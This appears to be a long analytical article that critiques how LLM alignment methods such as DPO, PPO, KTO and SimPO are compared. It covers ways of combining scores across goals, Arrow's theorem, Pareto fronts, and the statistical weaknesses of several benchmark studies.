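| Method | Factuality | Safety | Conciseness | Proactivity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.5 | 60.2 | 48.7 | 9.9 | 53.6 |
| Best-of-N | 62.6 | 68.9 | 33.5 | 20.2 | 52.6 |
| PPO | 58.9 | 86.2 | 56.1 | 46.1 | 53.6 |
| DPO | 66.2 | 91.7 | 25.6 | 63.2 | 52.2 |
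| KTO | 66.9 | 80.3 | 31.9 | 36.8 | 50.0 |
| ORPO | 62.1 | 71.2 | 44.1 | 22.7 | 55.9 |

Both tables use a sampling temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how random the answers are). The paper also reports results at 0.1, but gives two incompatible figures for PPO's conciseness on familiar prompts at that temperature, 64.2% and 30.6%. The safety scores for DPO and KTO in the first table also look wrong. Their separately listed components average 98.5% for DPO and 96.8% for KTO, which fits the paper's statement that DPO was the safest method on familiar prompts too.

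No method leads on every measure. DPO has the highest proactivity in both tables, PPO the highest conciseness and ORPO the highest diversity. KTO is first on factuality, but its 2.1-point lead over PPO and ORPO on familiar prompts counts as a tie, because the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points. On unfamiliar prompts, KTO and DPO are tied on factuality and clearly ahead of PPO. On a third test set, with harder instructions and a different collection of harmful requests, DPO and PPO are again well ahead on safety, at 98.0% and 98.4%, while KTO scored 77.3%.

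To check the judge, three experts labelled answers to 160 prompts as either worse than the reference or at least as good. They agreed with the judge on 98.4% of labels for safety, 84.8% for proactivity, 77.6% for factuality and 63.2% for conciseness. Random labelling would give 50% agreement, so the figure for conciseness is poor. The labelled answers came from four other language models, not from the six methods, so the labels can't show whether the judge's errors favour one of the methods.

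Some of the scores are themselves combinations, and these can mislead. On the third test set, the SFT model gave harmful answers to 91% of harmful requests but still scored 38.8% on safety, because it almost never refused harmless ones. A model that fulfilled every request would score 33%.

The "generalisation gap", a method's score on familiar prompts minus its score on unfamiliar ones, needs similar care. Every method except best-of-N scored between 52.9% and 53.7% on the conciseness of Reddit summaries, a task that barely appeared in training, although the team writes that DPO and KTO performed exceptionally well there. KTO scored 12.8 points higher on this task than on familiar prompts, while PPO scored 8.4 points lower, because KTO's score on familiar prompts was lower than PPO's.

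The ranking of DPO and KTO also changed with the base model. On LLaMA-7B, DPO gave harmful answers to 11.0% of the BeaverTails requests and KTO to 28.6%. On Qwen2, the rates were 42.4% for DPO and 16.9% for KTO. Chance in the choice of prompts can't explain gaps this large. However, Janiak and colleagues list only one set of hyperparameters and do not mention repeated training runs, so unequal tuning or an unlucky run could have caused the reversal. They describe the trade-offs as consistent across the two base models, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

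### Weights that change the winner

With equal weights, DPO has the highest mean score on familiar prompts, PPO on the unfamiliar ones and DPO again on the third set. The result is most sensitive to the weight on conciseness, where DPO does badly. Let $w$ be that weight, with the rest divided equally among the other four goals. On the unfamiliar prompts, PPO leads DPO by 30.5 points on conciseness and trails it by an average of 7.1 points on the other goals, so PPO's overall lead is

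$$30.5\,w-7.1\,(1-w)$$

This is zero when $w$ is about 19%. A developer who gives conciseness 15% of the weight would choose DPO, while one who gives it 25% would choose PPO. The same calculation for the other test sets gives these results:

| Test prompts | Highest mean with equal weights | Weight on conciseness at which DPO loses first place | New leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | DPO 71.5%, ORPO 70.8% | 23% | ORPO |
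| Unfamiliar | PPO 60.2%, DPO 59.8% | 19% | PPO |
| Harder | DPO 67.3%, PPO 62.3% | 33% | PPO |

Each of these weights is reasonable for some product, so the choice between DPO and its rivals depends heavily on the weight given to conciseness. Conciseness is also the goal on which the judge's assessments matched people's least.

Equal weights are not neutral either, because the goals overlap. Proactivity is defined so that harmful instructions count against an answer, and safety and proactivity rank all six methods in the same order on the unfamiliar prompts. Together these two goals get 40% of the weight, although many products rarely receive harmful requests. If factuality and conciseness are weighted equally and the other goals are dropped, PPO ranks first on the unfamiliar prompts with 57.5% and DPO ranks last with 45.9%, below the SFT model.

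### Comparing training, prompting and correction

The six methods at least produce answers that one judge can score in the same way. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, by Azmat, Abbas and colleagues at IBM (2025), tries to compare methods with less in common. It starts with three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, it tests four worked examples in the prompt, a version tuned to follow instructions, and "aligners", which are separate models that rewrite another model's answer.

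The framework has four parts. Detection is the ability to recognise a harmful answer. Quality is how often judges prefer the corrected answer to the base model's original. Efficiency covers time and memory, and robustness covers harmful requests, both plain and disguised. These are the results for the three aligners, with Mistral-7B as the base model and BeaverTails as the source of prompts for the first three measures:

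| Aligner | Detection (F1) | Corrected answer preferred | Seconds per 16 prompts | Mean harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| granite-aligner (2 billion parameters) | 0.77 | 99.8% | 12.5 | 0.16 |
| w2s-aligner (7 billion) | 0.82 | 94.4% | 20.0 | 0.06 |
| ethical-aligner (7 billion) | 0.73 | 63.7% | 19.6 | 0.05 |

F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are harmful with the share of harmful answers that are flagged, and 1 is perfect. The harm score runs from 0 (safe) to 1 (maximally harmful) and is averaged over plain harmful requests and four kinds of attack. Mistral-7B on its own scored 0.23. IBM's own granite-aligner is the best of the three on quality and speed but the worst under attack.

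Scores like these are comparable only if each test evaluates the method as part of a complete system, measuring the answer a user receives and the cost a developer pays. Every method's average also has to cover the same prompts, and a one-point difference has to mean the same thing for every method. The framework does not fully meet these conditions.

In the detection test, most models judged whether each response was harmful with a label such as yes or no. Two of the aligners didn't produce labels, so the team counted a response as flagged if the aligner's rewrite differed enough from it. The ethical-aligner changed so many responses that its F1 is about what labeling every response harmful would give.

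The quality test may not use the same prompts for each method. The granite-aligner rewrites only answers it flags as harmful, yet on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, judges preferred its version 99.5% of the time on average. A rate that high suggests that the team left unchanged answers out of the calculation. If so, a harmful answer that the aligner missed would not lower its score. The attack results suggest that it misses many. When attackers disguised requests with either of two simple codes, the harm scores for Mistral-7B were identical with and without the granite-aligner.

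The efficiency figures cover only the time for a single call to the correcting model. In a real service, the base model would first have to write an answer, whereas an instruction-tuned model could answer the user directly. The figures also leave out the resources used for training. The granite-aligner is much smaller than the other models, so its speed is weak evidence of how fast rewriting is as a method.

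The results are also incomplete. The team tested prompting for detection and for plain harmful requests, but not for quality or efficiency, and the aligners were the only method it tested under attack. The instruction-tuned models reflect everything their developers did to them, so the effect of one training method can't be isolated from their scores. For instance, the tuned Mistral had a harm score of 0.67 on plain harmful requests, against 0.39 for the untuned one. Azmat and colleagues do not name a winner, and they accept that they have no single metric to unite the four parts and that normalised scores may not represent the same level of performance.

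### Rules for combining scores

Even with comparable scores, different rules can produce different winners. These are the results of five rules on the familiar prompts in the first table of scores, with all five goals treated equally:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of the scores | DPO 71.5%, ORPO 70.8%, PPO 70.2% |
| Mean after rescaling each goal from 0 (worst method) to 1 (best) | ORPO 0.74, PPO 0.72, DPO 0.61 |
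| Geometric mean | ORPO 69.2%, PPO 68.3%, DPO 67.7% |
| Mean rank | PPO 2.7, ORPO 2.9, DPO 3.0 |
| Pairwise majority | No winner |

The recomputed safety scores would not change which method comes first under any of these rules. The leading methods have similar scores, so chance could change some of the results, but the rules could produce different rankings even if every score were exact.

According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), the plain mean is the default in well-known test suites such as GLUE and MMLU, despite criticism that it is sensitive to outliers and adds up gains that may not be comparable. A large gain on one goal can also offset deficits on many others. On the familiar prompts, ORPO needed 3.4 more points on any single goal to match DPO's mean.

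The spread of the scores affects the mean as much as the weights do. Proactivity varies by 40 points between methods and diversity by less than 3, so diversity has almost no influence on the plain mean. Rescaling the scores on each goal to run from 0 to 1 gives both goals the same influence and moves ORPO ahead of DPO. This is an improvement only if 3 points of diversity matter as much to users as 40 points of proactivity.

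The geometric mean multiplies the scores together and takes a root. Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, notes that multiplication heavily penalises a single failure. DPO's low conciseness score therefore lowers its combined score more than it would with the arithmetic mean.

Mean rank sorts the methods on each goal and averages their positions, so a lead of 0.2 points counts as much as a lead of 20. This avoids comparing units, but the order of two methods can depend on which others are tested. With all six methods, KTO is fourth by mean rank. Without the bottom two, SFT and best-of-N, KTO moves to first, because on some goals those two ranked above KTO but below its rivals. (With the recomputed safety scores, DPO moves from second to first instead.) Rescaling scores from 0 to 1 has the same weakness, since the worst and best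 methods set the scale. Without SFT, ORPO falls behind PPO under that rule.

Pairwise majority compares two methods at a time, and the one that does better on more goals wins. Only those two methods' scores matter, but the results of several comparisons may contradict each other.

A developer can set a minimum threshold on one goal, exclude the methods that miss it, and rank the rest on another goal. Suppose a model may give harmful answers to at most 20% of the BeaverTails requests and should otherwise be as concise as possible. DPO at 11.0% and PPO at 17.9% meet the limit, and PPO ranks first because it is more concise. If the limit is 15%, only DPO is left. Results near the limit need a margin for chance, because with 700 prompts, PPO's true rate could plausibly be slightly above 20%.

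Paunova recommends fixed limits for safety but warns that they can make a model refuse too many harmless requests, so a limit on harmful answers should usually be paired with a limit on false refusals. A developer can also rank the goals by priority and compare two methods on the second goal only if they tie on the first. The definition of a tie then has to allow for measurement error, or a meaningless gap of 0.1 points on the first goal will decide which method ranks higher.

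### A majority cycle

The scores on unfamiliar prompts contain an example of how pairwise majority can fail. Take DPO, PPO and KTO, and only three of the goals:

| Goal | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactivity | DPO 63.2% | PPO 46.1% | KTO 36.8% |
| Conciseness | PPO 56.1% | KTO 31.9% | DPO 25.6% |
| Factuality | KTO 66.9% | DPO 66.2% | PPO 58.9% |

DPO beats PPO on proactivity and factuality. PPO beats KTO on proactivity and conciseness. KTO beats DPO on conciseness and factuality. Every method wins one comparison and loses another, each by two goals to one, so no ranking is consistent with all three results.

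Most of these differences are too large to be due to chance in the choice of prompts, but KTO's lead of 0.7 points over DPO on factuality is small enough to treat as a tie. KTO and DPO then draw, with one goal each. The ranking is still inconsistent, because DPO beats PPO and PPO beats KTO, so DPO should beat KTO.

Such cycles also occur in comparisons of finished models. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, examined a version of the MMLU benchmark that records accuracy, time and the length of answers for each of 57 subjects. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. The team found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched many sets of metrics, so the figure does not mean most comparisons of three models produce a cycle.

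They also tested mean rank by adding one model to the 15 most accurate ones on each subject. On world history, adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than any of the 15, moved Claude 3 Opus from above GPT-3.5 to below it. They found such reversals in 44 subjects.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow, an economist, published a theorem in 1950 that explains why no simple repair to these rules removes every problem. It concerns rules that turn several rankings into one. In elections the rankings come from voters, while in a comparison of alignment methods they can come from goals. Suppose that there are at least three methods and at least two goals. Arrow proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

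- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is a complete ranking without cycles, although ties are possible.
- Weak Pareto: if every goal ranks A above B, so does the result.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of A and B in the result depends only on how each goal orders A and B, whatever the positions of other methods.
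- Non-dictatorship: no single goal always decides the order regardless of the others.

Pairwise majority fails the condition on ordering, because it can produce cycles. Mean rank fails independence, as the KTO example showed. Strict priority makes the first goal a dictator. Dictatorship is objectionable when the rankings come from different people, because combining their preferences raises questions of fairness. Those questions don't arise when combining goals, and a developer may well want safety to override everything else.

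The theorem rules out a rank-only rule that meets the conditions for every possible set of rankings, but a rule can still meet them on a particular set. If all the goals agree, any sensible rule gives the same answer. Gordienko and colleagues looked for weaker kinds of agreement that still prevent cycles. One is single-peakedness, which means that the methods can be placed in a line so that, on each goal, they rank lower the further they are from the top-ranked method in either direction. With three methods, this requires that one of them never comes last. In the cycle above, each method comes last on one goal, so the condition fails. In the MMLU data, it held for every subject in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics that the team tested.

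Weighted means avoid Arrow's theorem because they use the methods' scores and not just their order on each goal. If the scales and weights are fixed in advance, a weighted mean with positive weights always gives a complete ranking. It ranks method A above method B whenever A scores higher on every goal, and adding a third method never changes the order of A and B. But it does not meet Arrow's version of independence, because the order of A and B depends on the size of the gaps between their scores.

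To combine the scores, someone has to choose the scale and the weights. If a new method reduces harmful answers from 20% to 10%, a percentage scale counts this as ten times the improvement from 2% to 1%. A logarithmic scale counts both as equal, because each halves the number of harmful answers. Both scales put the methods in the same order on safety, but they can lead to different winners once safety is averaged with other goals. The right scale depends on how much each harmful answer matters, which can't be determined from the scores alone. Researchers can try to learn the weights from people's judgements, but they then have to choose whose judgements to use.

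Using more varied tests does not solve the problem either. According to Gordienko and colleagues, Zhang and Hardt (2024) applied Arrow's theorem to benchmarks made of many tasks, with the tasks as voters, and described a trade-off between diversity and stability. If all the tasks rank the methods in the same order, adding a method cannot change the order of the others under mean rank, but most of the tasks are redundant. Tasks that disagree cover more of what users might need, but they also make the result more sensitive to adding an irrelevant method. A stable ranking may therefore come from a benchmark that tests only one kind of ability.

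### The no-free-lunch theorem

A developer who averages over contexts instead of goals also has to choose weights. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and William Macready proved results, known as no-free-lunch theorems, about averages that count every possible problem equally. The theorem for learning from data is that all methods have the same average accuracy on unseen cases if the average gives equal weight to every possible relationship between questions and correct answers.

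For example, a model might have to pick the better of two answers for each of three new prompts. There are eight possible combinations of correct picks. Whatever the model chooses, it gets all three right in one of the eight cases, two right in three cases, one right in three cases and none right in one case, for an average of 1.5. Training can't raise this average, because each pattern in the training data is followed equally often by each of the eight combinations.

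If method A beats method B on some of these problems, B must therefore beat A on others. This refutes the claim that one method is best in every context only if those contexts include worlds where people's past preferences are no guide to their future ones. In real contexts, someone who prefers a polite and accurate answer to one question will usually prefer the same for a similar question. Methods that learn such regularities can have a higher average over the contexts developers face. The large gains Ouyang and colleagues measured over untreated GPT-3 would be impossible if the uniform average described real use.

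The theorem therefore can't show that DPO, PPO and the other methods are equally good in practice, or that any two of them change order in contexts that matter. It covers the average claim for only one set of weights, which no developer has a reason to use.

### Using a Pareto front

A Pareto front requires neither weights nor a common scale, but it doesn't give a complete ranking. It excludes only dominated methods. A method is dominated if another scores at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. Changing a goal's scale doesn't affect the front as long as the scores stay in the same order.

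If a developer cares only about safety and conciseness on the unfamiliar prompts, the front narrows the six methods to PPO and DPO. PPO scores 86.2% on safety and 56.1% on conciseness. It beats SFT, best-of-N, KTO and ORPO on both goals, so it is a better choice than those four however the developer weights the goals. DPO remains because it is safer than PPO, at 91.7%, although it scores only 25.6% on conciseness. The front doesn't rank PPO and DPO against each other.

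Adding goals makes it harder to eliminate a method. With all five goals, none of the six methods dominates another on the unfamiliar prompts. ORPO is ahead of best-of-N on four goals and fails to dominate it only because best-of-N scores 0.5 points higher on factuality, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Before testing, a developer can set a margin for each goal and ignore any deficit smaller than that. With a margin of 2 points on factuality, ORPO dominates best-of-N and PPO dominates SFT, so the developer can eliminate best-of-N and SFT. The margin should reflect a loss the developer would accept.

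A method can also be on the front without having the highest weighted mean under any set of weights. On the familiar prompts, no method dominates best-of-N, but the average of DPO's and ORPO's scores is higher than best-of-N's score on each of the five goals. At least one of those two methods therefore has a higher weighted mean than best-of-N, whatever the weights. Best-of-N could still be the right choice for a developer who needs a minimum level on several goals, since DPO and ORPO may each fall below one of the minimums.

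To choose between the methods left on a front, the developer has to decide how much of one goal to give up for another. In the example with two goals, DPO is 5.5 points safer and PPO is 30.5 points more concise. DPO is better if a point of safety is worth more than about 5.5 points of conciseness, and PPO is better if it is worth less.

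## Checking a ranking against other model sizes, data and tasks

A developer who has decided how to weigh safety against brevity still doesn't know whether the winning method will win again on a larger model, with more data or on a different task. Spangher and colleagues ranked their methods on a single model size, so their results can't show whether the ranking depends on size. Li varied the size across about 240 training runs in a single codebase, oxRL, and reported that the ranking reverses completely between small and large models, but the data supports a more limited claim.

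### The oxRL study

Li started with the developer's instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 at 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The training questions were the 7,473 problems in the training set of GSM8K, the collection of school mathematics problems. SFT used the reference solutions, while DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO used pairs of model-generated answers. SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO are online methods related to GRPO.

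These are the percentages of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems that each model answered correctly and in the required format:

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
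| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |
| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | not run | not run |
| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | not run | not run |

SGRPO won at 1.5 billion parameters, but each of its runs needed two GPUs, and Li left it out at larger sizes. SimPO's win at 7 billion therefore doesn't show that it overtook SGRPO. Only the five offline methods can be compared across the two sizes. Their order is SFT, IPO, KTO, DPO, SimPO at 1.5 billion parameters and SimPO, DPO, IPO, KTO, SFT at 7 billion. Of the ten pairs, only IPO and KTO keep their order, so the reversal is nearly complete, with a Kendall's tau of $(1-9)/10=-0.8$.

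Some of the nine swaps could be due to chance. Only four involve gaps of more than two standard errors at both sizes, by a rough calculation from the number of test problems and the spread between runs at 1.5 billion parameters. These are SimPO's swaps with SFT, IPO and KTO, and DPO's swap with SFT. SimPO leads DPO by 2.0 points at 7 billion parameters, with a standard error of about 1.4, so the two are statistically tied at that size.

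Even this calculation is too generous, because it ignores the variation between training runs at 7 billion parameters. Li ran two seeds per method at that size, but a bug kept the seed from reaching the component that shuffles the training examples. The order of the examples never changed, so both runs of each offline method were identical, which is why the paper reports standard deviations of 0.0 for SFT, DPO and SimPO.

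Li found the bug, fixed it and repeated the offline runs at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds each. SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%, and DPO's from 51.2% to 49.1%. A single run can evidently be several points from the average, so the smaller gaps at 7 billion parameters might disappear if those runs were repeated. The 9.4-point gap between SimPO and SFT would probably remain.

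### Size, LoRA or the starting model

At 7 billion parameters, full fine-tuning was too demanding for the hardware, so Li used LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves the model's original weight matrices as they are and adds a correction to each one:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

$W$ is the original matrix, $s$ is a fixed scale, and $B$ and $A$ are two much thinner matrices. Training changes only $B$ and $A$. Li gave them an inner dimension of 16, so for a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, LoRA trains 128,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

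To check whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li trained three methods at 3 billion parameters in both ways:

| Method | 3B, full fine-tuning | 3B, LoRA | 7B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.7 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 18.4 | 18.0 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 14.4 | 16.0 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 6.9 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

The order at 3 billion parameters is the same with and without LoRA, which is evidence against LoRA as the explanation. Li calls this a 2×2 design, but one of the four cells, full fine-tuning at 7 billion parameters, is empty. So LoRA could still affect the order only at the larger size, as Li partly concedes.

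The LoRA scores for SFT (18.04%) and SimPO (6.90%) are also odd, because they match the scores from Li's original runs with full fine-tuning to two decimal places. Two ways of training could solve exactly the same number of problems by chance, but this is unlikely for two methods out of three. The LoRA setting may have had no effect in those runs. Training times are also hard to explain. Runs at 3 billion parameters took 12 or 13 minutes with either LoRA or full fine-tuning, while those at 7 billion took more than five hours. A model a little over twice as large shouldn't need 25 times as long, so something else may have changed between the two sizes.

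Li attributes the rise in DPO's score between 3 and 7 billion parameters, from 16.0% to 83.9%, to model scale. Most of that rise came from the starting model, which went from 10.7% to 75.8% without any of this training. A ranking should compare how much each method adds to its starting model. With LoRA, SFT's gain fell from 7.4 points to 0.6, DPO's rose from 5.3 to 8.0, and SimPO went from a loss of 3.8 to a gain of 10.0. These changes are still large, but much smaller than the rises of 58 to 79 points in the methods' scores that the paper reports.

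The low starting score of 10.7% at 3 billion parameters is misleading because it comes from strict matching, which counts an answer only if it appears in the required format. Under flexible matching, which also accepts other formats, the same model scores 62.9%. SFT raised the strict score to 18.0% in the original run but lowered the flexible one to 44.3%, so whether training appears to help depends on the matching method.

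### Answer format and the order at 7 billion parameters

The format of the answers also affects the ranking at 7 billion parameters:

| Method | Strict matching | Flexible matching |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |

Under flexible matching, SimPO drops from first to fourth, and its lead over SFT shrinks from 9.4 points to 0.7, which is a tie. The order at 1.5 billion parameters is the same under both measures, so tau between the two sizes rises from −0.8 to −0.2.

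But flexible matching can also score answers wrongly. SimPO's flexible score is almost 5 points below its strict one, which can happen if the scoring program picks up a different number from later in the response. An answer that passes strict matching is correct, so the SimPO model must have solved at least 85.8% of the problems. If each method gets the higher of its two scores, SimPO leads SFT by 5.5 points. Format therefore seems to explain only part of SimPO's lead.

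The order of DPO and SFT reverses with model size under both measures. At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT is ahead by 5.3 points under strict matching and by 5.8 under flexible matching (the 5.8 comes from the run before the bug fix). At 7 billion, DPO is ahead by 7.4 and 4.7 points. This is the best-supported reversal in the study, though Li doesn't emphasise it. The training data may be the cause rather than the loss function, because SFT used GSM8K's own solutions and DPO used generated answers. Imitating the reference solutions may teach a small model a lot but a large one very little.

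### SimPO's settings

The reversals that involve SimPO also depend on its hyperparameters. Li set $\beta$ to 0.1 for DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO, but $\beta$ does not have the same meaning in each. DPO sums the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, while SimPO averages them. For answers of 100 tokens, the same $\beta$ makes SimPO's preference signal roughly 100 times weaker than DPO's.

Li also required the better answer to lead by a margin of 0.5. With $\beta=0.1$, the better answer reaches that margin only if its average log-probability per token is $0.5/0.1=5$ higher, which means its tokens must be, on average, about 150 times as probable as those in the worse answer. Almost no pair will reach the margin, so training keeps pushing nearly as hard on pairs that the model already ranks correctly as on the others.

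Li writes that the DPO variants ran with their published defaults, but Meng and colleagues used values of 2 or more for SimPO's $\beta$ in their own experiments. SimPO's poor scores on the smaller models may therefore be a result of the setting. SimPO came first at 7 billion parameters under strict matching with the same setting, so the setting alone can't explain the reversal. But a well-tuned SimPO might not have been behind at 1.5 billion parameters, in which case the ranking would not have reversed.

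### Twenty DPO variants

In a separate experiment Li trained DPO and 19 variants of it at 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds each, and compared every variant with DPO. The Bonferroni correction for 19 tests puts the threshold for a p-value at 0.0026. These are some of the results:

| Method | Mean score | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
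| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

SimPO is the only variant that differs significantly from DPO, and it performs worse. Li concludes that developers can safely use plain DPO because changes to the loss function bring negligible gains.

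The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. With five runs per method and a corrected significance threshold of 0.0026, a variant needs a true improvement over DPO of about 3.5 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of passing. DPO's standard deviation in this experiment is 2.3 points, so the improvement would have to be about 8 points. The usual formula for the number of runs is too lenient here because it assumes a single test at the 5% level. Li states that the design has 80% power to detect an effect of 1 point, or 0.8 standard deviations, but an effect of 0.8 standard deviations would pass the corrected threshold only about 2% of the time.

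A confidence interval gives a better idea of which differences are consistent with the data. Before correction for multiple tests, the 95% interval for ORPO's advantage over DPO runs from about 1 to 7 points, so ORPO might be slightly or much better. After correction the two are statistically tied, which is only weak evidence that they are equal.

The spread between runs is also uncertain. DPO's standard deviation is 2.3 points in this experiment but 0.6 in the three repeated runs after the bug fix. Li also reports that 12 of the 20 methods finished training with exactly the same loss for all five seeds, as if the bug had affected them too. Yet every method's test scores vary between seeds. The tests always used the model's most probable next token, so identical models should have had identical scores.

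Li then ranks a developer's choices by how much they matter, with about 50 points for model size, 10 for the type of training, 9 for using online rather than offline methods and 1 for the loss function. The figure for the loss function is too low. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO, IPO and KTO were within 1.2 points of each other before the bug fix but up to 3.2 points apart after it. In the experiment with 20 methods, models trained with the SimPO and ORPO loss functions scored almost 16 points apart.

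### Tests outside the training task

Li also tested five of the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems that is harder than GSM8K. SFT scored 27.0%, SimPO 26.7%, KTO 26.6%, SGRPO 26.6% and DPO 26.5%. Li describes the rankings as inverted because SimPO rose from last on GSM8K to second on MATH, while SGRPO fell from first to fourth.

These five scores are effectively tied. The highest and lowest differ by 0.54 points, or 27 problems out of 5,000, which is less than the standard error of a single score (about 0.6 points). Another set of similar problems could easily produce any other order.

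On three tests of general knowledge and common sense, the trained models' averages range from 59.0% to 59.5%, compared with 59.3% for the starting model. At 7 billion parameters, the range is 0.7 points. Li infers that the choice of method is irrelevant outside the training task. But the tests measured whether a short course of training on school mathematics affects other abilities, and it hardly does with any of the methods. The results can't show whether the methods would differ if a developer used them to train models on data for those other tasks.

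Mathematics scores also don't measure alignment. A model can solve every problem in GSM8K and still give dangerous advice or ignore what a user asked for. Li tested neither safety nor conversation, so the reversal between DPO and SFT applies only to teaching a model mathematics. It makes a similar reversal on helpfulness or safety more plausible but does not show that one occurs. That possibility is a good reason to follow Li's advice to test at the size one will deploy.

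### The amount and quality of data

The amount of training data can change a ranking too. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) compared four methods on MATH with 100, 500 and 7,500 training examples. RFT is SFT on a model's own correct answers.

| Method | 100 examples | 500 examples | 7,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 67–71% | 74% | 78% |
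| SFT | 44% | 61% | 72% |
| GRPO | 49% | 70% | 48% |
| RFT | 52% | 49% | 47% |

DPO always ranks first, but the order of the other three methods changes each time. Their order at 7,500 examples is the reverse of their order at 100, so Kendall's tau between the two rankings of all four methods is 0.

The table has no error bars. According to the paper's appendix, the held-out test had 100 problems and checked whether the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one. If that is the test behind these scores, guessing would score 50%, and the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 7 points. GRPO's 9-point lead over SFT at 500 examples could then be due to chance, while SFT's 24-point lead at 7,500 could not. The gap between the two methods clearly depends on the amount of data, but the scores don't establish that their ranking reverses. The test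 also suits DPO, which trains on the same kind of comparison.

Xu and colleagues have an explanation for GRPO's decline. GRPO learns by comparing several answers to the same problem, so it learns nothing when all of them are right or all of them are wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ and writes $K$ answers, this happens with probability

$$p^K+(1-p)^K$$

With eight answers, fewer than 1% of problems give no signal when $p=0.5$, compared with about 66% when $p=0.95$ or $p=0.05$. GRPO should therefore work best on problems of medium difficulty for the model being trained, and changing the base model or problem set can remove that advantage. The team did not test separately whether this caused the decline in the table.

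They also derived how wrong labels affect DPO and IPO, in a simplified setting with only two possible answers. The log-margin is the logarithm of how many times more probable the better answer is than the worse one. With perfect labels, DPO raises this margin without limit. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are the wrong way round, the two kinds of pair pull in opposite directions, and they balance at

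$$\Delta^*=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

IPO's target margin is finite even with clean labels, and wrong labels only lower it. In training, DPO's margin fell from 1,041 with clean labels to 114, 97 and 64 when 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels were wrong, while IPO's stayed about the same. The formula matched these values after the team fitted one scaling factor to the clean data. So label quality affects the two methods differently, but a larger margin doesn't reliably mean better answers. On AIME, a test of harder competition problems, the correlation between margin and accuracy was only about 0.13.

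The same paper contains evidence that some rankings do hold on other base models. The team trained three models of similar size on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, with five seeds for each preference method, and measured how well they followed precise instructions:

| Method | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | Qwen3.5 (9B) | Ministral (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 66.5 | 60.9 | 73.9 |
| DPO | 65.1 | 60.6 | 71.9 |
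| KTO | 64.2 | 60.4 | 72.2 |
| IPO | 64.2 | 59.7 | 70.3 |
| ORPO | 52.6 | 51.2 | 49.5 |

The only swap is between DPO and KTO on Ministral, where the gap of 0.3 points is a tie.

SimPO beats ORPO by 10 to 24 points here, whereas in oxRL, ORPO beat SimPO by almost 16. Chance can't explain differences this large, but the two studies used different models, sizes, data, tasks and settings, so we can't tell from them which condition matters. Tuning is probably part of the explanation. ORPO scored well below SFT on all three models, and on two of them its scores had standard deviations of more than 6 points, which suggests unstable training. The appendix gives a single learning rate for all experiments, 20 times the one Li used.

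Another experiment shows that a single setting can produce a large gap between methods. On mathematics, with preference pairs that the model had generated itself, SimPO reached 75% and DPO 50%. DPO's reference model normally stays fixed throughout training, but when Xu and colleagues updated it every 200 steps, DPO reached 73%. The first two results alone would suggest that SimPO is far better for this task.

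### The amount of computing power

Online methods can keep learning for as long as the budget lasts, so their order may depend on when one stops. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied this with more than 400,000 GPU-hours of training, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems with checkable answers. They held back 1,000 problems, tested the model on them every 100 steps, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the share it solved:

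$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$C$ is the compute spent so far, $R_0$ is the starting score, and $A$ is the ceiling that the score approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the method has made half of its total gain, and $B$ is how steeply the score rises. A method with a higher ceiling can improve more slowly at first, in which case the ranking changes with the compute budget.

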